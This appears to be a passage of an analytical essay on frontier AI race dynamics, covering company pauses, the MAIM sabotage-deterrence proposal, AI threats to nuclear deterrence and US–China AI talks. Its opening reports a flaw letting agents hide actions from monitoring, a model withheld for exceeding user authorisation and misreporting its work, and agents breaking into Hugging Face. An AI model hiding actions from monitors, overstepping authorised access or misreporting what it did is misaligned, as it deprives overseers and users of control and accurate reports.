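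At the recent pace of the frontier, 11 days of progress adds about 0.4 points on Epoch's index, too little for anyone to notice. In return for those 11 days, OpenAI found holes in its security that it badly needed to close. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, which had carried out a pilot review earlier in the year, reported several more, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

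Companies lost more ground by holding back a product. In late September OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). The company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. Its replacement came out about seven weeks later, which is also the median time a model spends at the top of Epoch's index. Anthropic and Google both released new leading models during those weeks. OpenAI lost some ground in public comparisons, but it could still raise money and, once the replacement was out, claim to be ahead on some tests.

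### Keeping a lead or spending it

The case against a company pausing alone is strongest when its lead is short. Suppose a company is seven weeks ahead and stops for three months, while its closest rival continues at the same pace. The rival catches up after seven weeks and is about six weeks ahead by the end. The three-month pause delays the world's arrival at each new level of capability by only seven weeks, because the rival gets there regardless.

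On the other hand, a lead does nothing for safety if the company never uses it to slow down. If the careful company always releases its models as soon as they are ready, its seven-week lead only makes dangerous capabilities arrive seven weeks sooner. It can do safety research on the best models and advise governments in the meantime, but so could whichever company was in second place, with models almost as good. A company that waits for a comfortable margin before slowing down may wait until the technology has become dangerous.

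The events of 2026 do not fully support either argument, because the companies found ways to use a lead that set them back less than a long pause would have. Anthropic gave software makers and banks access to Mythos Preview for about two months before it sold a similar model to the public. It lost sales but could continue its research. OpenAI gave up 11 days of training and improved its security considerably. These were small measures against known problems, and a harder problem, such as a model that deceives its developers, could take far longer than seven weeks to solve.

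A company that withholds a model from release can still use it for its own research, which is a drawback for anyone who fears a runaway lead. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company is holding the model back for safety or hoarding it, so rivals may assume the latter.

In mid-September Amodei called on the leading companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. If every company slowed down equally, none would lose its lead. He committed Anthropic to act on its own only on the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match that. Of his proposals, only the evaluators would barely reduce a company's lead, but they could be more useful than they seem, since an agreement on pace will hold only if somebody can check what the companies are training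 in private.

Anthropic released no new version of Fable or Mythos between early September and November. Dianne Penn, who manages its research products, attributed this partly to longer and more varied testing. "Pacing is not like pausing," she told Hindustan Times. By December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released stronger models than the ones they had in September. A law could slow every American company at once, and observers expected the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections to help supporters of AI safety regulation. Such a law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so the government would take up the companies' argument that slowing down means falling behind.

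## The proposal to deter a runaway lead by sabotage

A government that expects to fall behind for good can speed up its own AI work, try to slow the leader down, steal the leader's models, negotiate, or rely on its nuclear weapons for protection. If it thinks none of these will work in time, it may consider attacking the leader's AI projects, for much the same reason that some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s.

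Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed using this danger to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. *Superintelligence Strategy*, their paper, describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid to dominate the others through AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

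### How the standoff would work

The premise is that a state with sole control of superintelligent AI could invent weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might even be able to disarm their nuclear forces. Promises of good behaviour wouldn't reassure those rivals. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives the example of Russia, which would take no comfort in an American promise to use such an AI only for peaceful purposes.

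Rivals would therefore interfere before the project was finished. They would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and at the extreme threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. If every government expects this, rushing to build superintelligence looks like a bad choice, and limits and inspections look better.

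According to the proposal, great powers will end up in roughly this position by default, because AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but it would have to use time and money that its competitors were spending on research.

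Under the proposal, governments would have to work to keep the standoff stable. They would have to tell each other which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond, allow some inspection, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. They would also have to avoid protecting their AI projects too well. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something similar in 1972, when they agreed by treaty to limit their defences against each other's missiles.

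Critics have mostly argued that MAIM compares poorly with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable trigger, a visible attack and near-certain retaliation, and find that MAIM clearly has none of them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while MAIM threatens to sabotage a project before it succeeds. They argue that MAIM therefore needs neither retaliation nor certainty about who carried out the sabotage. They add that it only has to hold for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

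That reply is fair, but a threat to sabotage a project still requires that the rival can detect the project in time, that both sides know roughly what will provoke an attack, and that the attack works without starting a war.

### Seeing the project in time

Jason Ross Arnold examines the first requirement in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). It is one of the better criticisms of Hendrycks's idea, and was published in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and can't be photographed. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might wrongly conclude that China was surging ahead in AI. American spies might also miss a new model design. At least a dozen American laboratories work on advanced models, some at several sites,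 so a foreign intelligence service has a lot to watch.

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1, which he says surprised policymakers and perhaps American intelligence. But R1 didn't surprise most AI researchers, so the models that companies keep to themselves are better evidence for his point.

More intensive spying also has drawbacks. A spy who can tell how far a project has got can probably also steal its methods, so the target can't distinguish monitoring from theft. And a state that fears sabotage has a strong reason to understate its progress.

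Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but it isn't an adequate defence of the proposal, because misjudging a rival is more dangerous when a government acts on the misjudgement, as it would under MAIM.

Writers on the proposal also disagree about how much time a rival would have to act. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections in which AI systems that do all their own research would need months or years to reach superintelligence. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay published by MIRI that gives only his own views, David Abecassis thinks it plausible that this could happen too quickly for anyone to notice and respond. A rival with a sabotage plan ready could act within months, but it could act within days only if its government had already decided to, which would be frightening.

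### Agreeing on the line

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved, as the trigger for sabotage. Abecassis objects that this comes very late. By then, the gap between an ordinary use of AI, such as writing software, and a decisive weapon may be tiny. The leader can also approach the trigger in small steps, each too minor to justify an attack. Companies already use AI for a growing part of their research, and it's hard to say when help becomes automation. An earlier trigger has a different problem. A model that is better at programming is also better at AI research, so banning progress in one would come close to banning progress in the other.

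Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work even if the threshold for retaliation is vague. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But the comparison makes MAIM look more workable than it is, because a blackout across half a country is a single event that everyone would notice, while the automation of research is gradual and happens inside private companies.

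They add that if talks fail to make the line clear, the first acts of sabotage will show that somebody thinks it has been crossed. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that MAIM works even if the victim doesn't know who attacked. Sabotage can serve as a warning only if the victim recognises it as sabotage and guesses correctly what prompted it. If a training run fails for no obvious reason and the engineers assume a software fault, they will try again.

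The proposal is also circular, as Abecassis points out. *Superintelligence Strategy* says the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. But if states need inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage, they can't make a believable threat until they have those inspections. He prefers lines that outsiders can monitor now, such as limits on the production of advanced chips and the amount of computing power in one place. These limits would hold up a good deal of useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

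### Stopping the work without a war

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers track a training run closely, and if something corrupts it, they can go back to the last good copy. The Stuxnet worm, the most famous cyberattack on machinery, probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other, and both continued their projects, but more slowly. He admits that the sample is limited, and players in a game don't risk losing real data centres.

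A delay may still be worthwhile if the lagging state uses it to catch up. Theft could serve the same purpose with less violence, as one defender of the paper noted in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article. The threat to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, and stealing the rival's model closes that gap.

Physical attacks might do more damage, but they would hit the territory of a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them. Even cyberattacks carry some of this risk, since the Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination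 than nuclear war. They also note that most people still regard training an AI as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage.

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND raised another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or suffers a successful attack, so it has little more to lose by defying the threat than by obeying it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The threat may steer the state away from the riskiest methods, and if the state hardens its sites instead, it spends money it could have spent on research and reveals what it intends. On this account, MAIM would slow and channel a race that may continue anyway, which is much less than its name suggests.

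### Waiting or attacking

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the lagging state's choice depends on. Suppose its leaders score the future at 0 if things stay roughly as they are, and at −100 if the rival comes to dominate them permanently or there is a major war. They think an attack on the rival's data centres has a 50 percent chance of stopping the project and a 20 percent chance of starting a major war. Let *p* be the probability they assign to the rival's lead being decisive.

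- Waiting is worth −100*p*.
- Attacking is worth −20 − 50*p*. The 20 is the risk of war, and the 50*p* is there because the attack fails half of the time.

| Belief that the lead is decisive | Wait | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10 | −25 |
| 40% | −40 | −40 |
| 60% | −60 | −50 |
| 90% | −90 | −65 |

When *p* is above 40 percent, attacking looks better than waiting. Suppose the leaders believe it is 60 percent, but a well-informed observer would say 5. They attack, and their true expected loss is 22.5, compared with 5 if they had waited. Even if the rival has done nothing unusual, a boastful company or a bad intelligence estimate could be enough to move *p* from 10 to 60 percent, and the missile gap showed how far off an honest estimate can be.

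This calculation can also account for Abecassis's doubts. If the attack has only a 20 percent chance of stopping the project, and the risk of war is unchanged, it is not worth it at any *p* below certainty. But covert sabotage with the same chance of success and a 2 percent risk of war looks worthwhile once *p* passes 10 percent. So a government that follows this logic would act early and on thin evidence, starting low on the ladder.

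In principle, the leader can change the result without slowing down. If it could convince its rival that there was only a 50 percent chance it would abuse a decisive lead, the threshold for an open attack would rise from 40 to 80 percent. But convincing a rival of that is difficult, and assurances about the leader's intentions don't help if the rival fears that the leader will lose control of its AI.

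Suppose that instead of choosing at once, the state can wait a month, learn for certain whether the lead is decisive, and attack only if it is. At a *p* of 60 percent, waiting is worth −42, which is better than attacking now (−50) or never (−60). The danger is that the project finishes during the month, but in this example waiting is still the best choice unless the leaders put the chance of that above 44 percent. Arnold worries that fast progress pushes them over such a threshold, and each side knows the other is making the same calculation.

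### Could AI cancel a nuclear deterrent?

Much of *p* depends on nuclear weapons. A state with a second-strike capability can still retaliate after a nuclear attack, so a rival that attacked it would risk its own cities, however far ahead that rival was. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, therefore treat the ability to defeat nuclear deterrents as a condition for any decisive military advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligent AI might meet that condition. The Stanford political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to get round them.

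Missile submarines survive because nobody can find them. AI could help find them by picking out faint traces in recordings from thousands of underwater sensors, or by steering cheap drones that follow a submarine from port. This prospect is called a "transparent ocean". But the sea is noisy, and software can only find a signal that a sensor has picked up. The attacker also has to follow every submarine continuously, because sightings quickly go out of date. A submarine moving at 9 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 250 square kilometres one hour after a sighting, and about 25,000 after ten hours. The defender can use decoys, make noise and destroy the sensors, with its own AI to help.

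In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's truck-mounted missiles for weeks, but the coalition could not confirm afterwards that they had destroyed a single launcher. Satellites are far better now, and AI can search their pictures as they arrive, which probably makes launchers on land more exposed than those at sea. But a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour can get 20 kilometres away during a missile's half-hour flight. The attacker would have to track the truck throughout the flight and redirect the warhead. Clouds can block the view, and the defender can hide launchers in tunnels and put out inflatable decoys.

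**Command systems.** An attacker might leave the weapons alone and stop the order to fire from reaching them, which seems the most natural job for an AI that is good at hacking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a state could enter a confrontation without realising that someone had already compromised its systems, and both sides could then expect to win. Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear states could probably protect their systems well enough by keeping them simple and disconnected, or by giving officers permission in advance to fire if they lose contact. The Soviet "dead hand" system, built to launch missiles if an attack killed the leadership, is an extreme example. Each of these measures makes retaliation more certain and accidental war more likely. Rendall and colleagues expect states that are losing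 ground to find automation especially tempting.

**Missile defence.** Missile defences don't have to be perfect if a first strike has already destroyed most of the missiles. Suppose a state has 600 warheads, about as many as China has by recent estimates. If a first strike destroys 95 percent of them and defences stop 90 percent of the rest, three warheads still arrive and could destroy three cities. To cut the risk of losing even one city to about 9 percent, the strike would have to destroy 99.5 percent of the warheads and the defences would have to stop 97 percent of the rest. AI could help with the hardest part of missile defence, telling warheads from decoys, but a state would still have to build the interceptors. In 2025 the United States had 44 of the main type that protects its own territory, more than 20 years after deploying the first.

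The attacker's greatest difficulty may be that all of this has to work together the first time. No one can rehearse the simultaneous destruction of another country's submarines, and a government would have to risk its cities on an AI's assurance that the plan was sound. Fearon's position therefore seems stronger for any AI that resembles today's. It is harder to be confident about a true superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues repeat the suggestion that people who speculate about what it could do are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That comparison is a reason to distrust confident answers of either kind, though factories and ships would still take time to build.

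A state can lose confidence in its deterrent long before the deterrent fails. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a state quick to strike in a crisis. Soviet overestimates of the Pershing II's range show how such a fear can arise.

### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also give rivals a reason to attack the project. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments understand this. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack it with conventional or cyber weapons, hoping that a limited strike would lead only to a limited war. Katzke and Futerman allow that a rival might not attack if it doesn't grasp what is at stake, if the project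 stays secret, or if the rival believes it can still win.

The last exception probably best describes 2026. China is about seven months behind, so it has good reason to keep trying to catch up and little reason to attack. By the same logic, an attack would become more likely if the United States widened its lead, a risk that advocates of a larger lead rarely mention.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the argument for racing as a table of payoffs for two countries. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore gets more by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the table overrates racing, because a race makes nuclear war and other catastrophes more likely, leaves less time for safety research, and may not even give the winner control over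 the loser.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that these costs reduce the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 and the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1. A country that expects its rival to race should still race, since 1 is better than 0, but one that expects restraint should now hold back, since 3 is better than 2. With these numbers, holding back has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance that the rival will hold back is above one half. Katzke and Futerman call such a situation a trust dilemma. Verification is much more valuable here than in the racers' version, because a country that only needs confidence in its rival can get it from inspectors. In the racers' version, inspectors would change nothing, because a country does better by racing whatever its rival does.

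Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, identify three dangers in a race: the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, or the winner might lose control of what it had built, in which case everybody loses. They are unsure how likely preventive war is. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over something that looks harmless. But they think a state might risk nuclear war if its rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself, as the United States did over missiles in Cuba. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

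Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, so they want the United States to work on safety and avoid provoking a race. Their argument depends heavily on that reading of China. They concede that racing might be justified against an opponent who was certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible.

### Buying time with inspections

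Both supporters and critics of MAIM want governments to know more about each other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja mention location-reporting chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy, like past arms programmes that states managed to verify. Frontier AI development in 2026 doesn't fit that description, because the companies that build the strongest models also sell chatbots, and the chips that serve their customers can also run automated researchers.

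An inspector who can tell these uses apart may learn things worth stealing. Governments might therefore begin with cruder measures, such as counting chips and recording how much power each site uses. These could show that a rival had not moved most of its computing power into a secret research programme. That would lower *p* and make it safer to wait another month, though the measures would not reveal a new algorithm.

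### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials have tried to talk about AI risk before. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a large American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 and found that the Chinese side considered runaway AI an academic worry and wanted to discuss export controls. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". That November the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments.

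Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but it produced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue". The two official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise nearly identical.

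Before the channel can work, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, each government would need rules that make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. He expects one likely trigger for using the channel to be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

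On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would also use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

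Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a broader and vaguer version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held the session both governments had promised for November.

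An incident channel would help keep accidents from being mistaken for sabotage. An AI agent that strays into a Chinese laboratory's network looks much like the first rung of the sabotage ladder, and a quick, believable message that it was an accident could stop China from escalating. But the channel is for accidents and attacks, so a government would have no obligation to disclose that its companies were close to automating AI research.

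Neither side has offered to slow down. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent calls the American companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.
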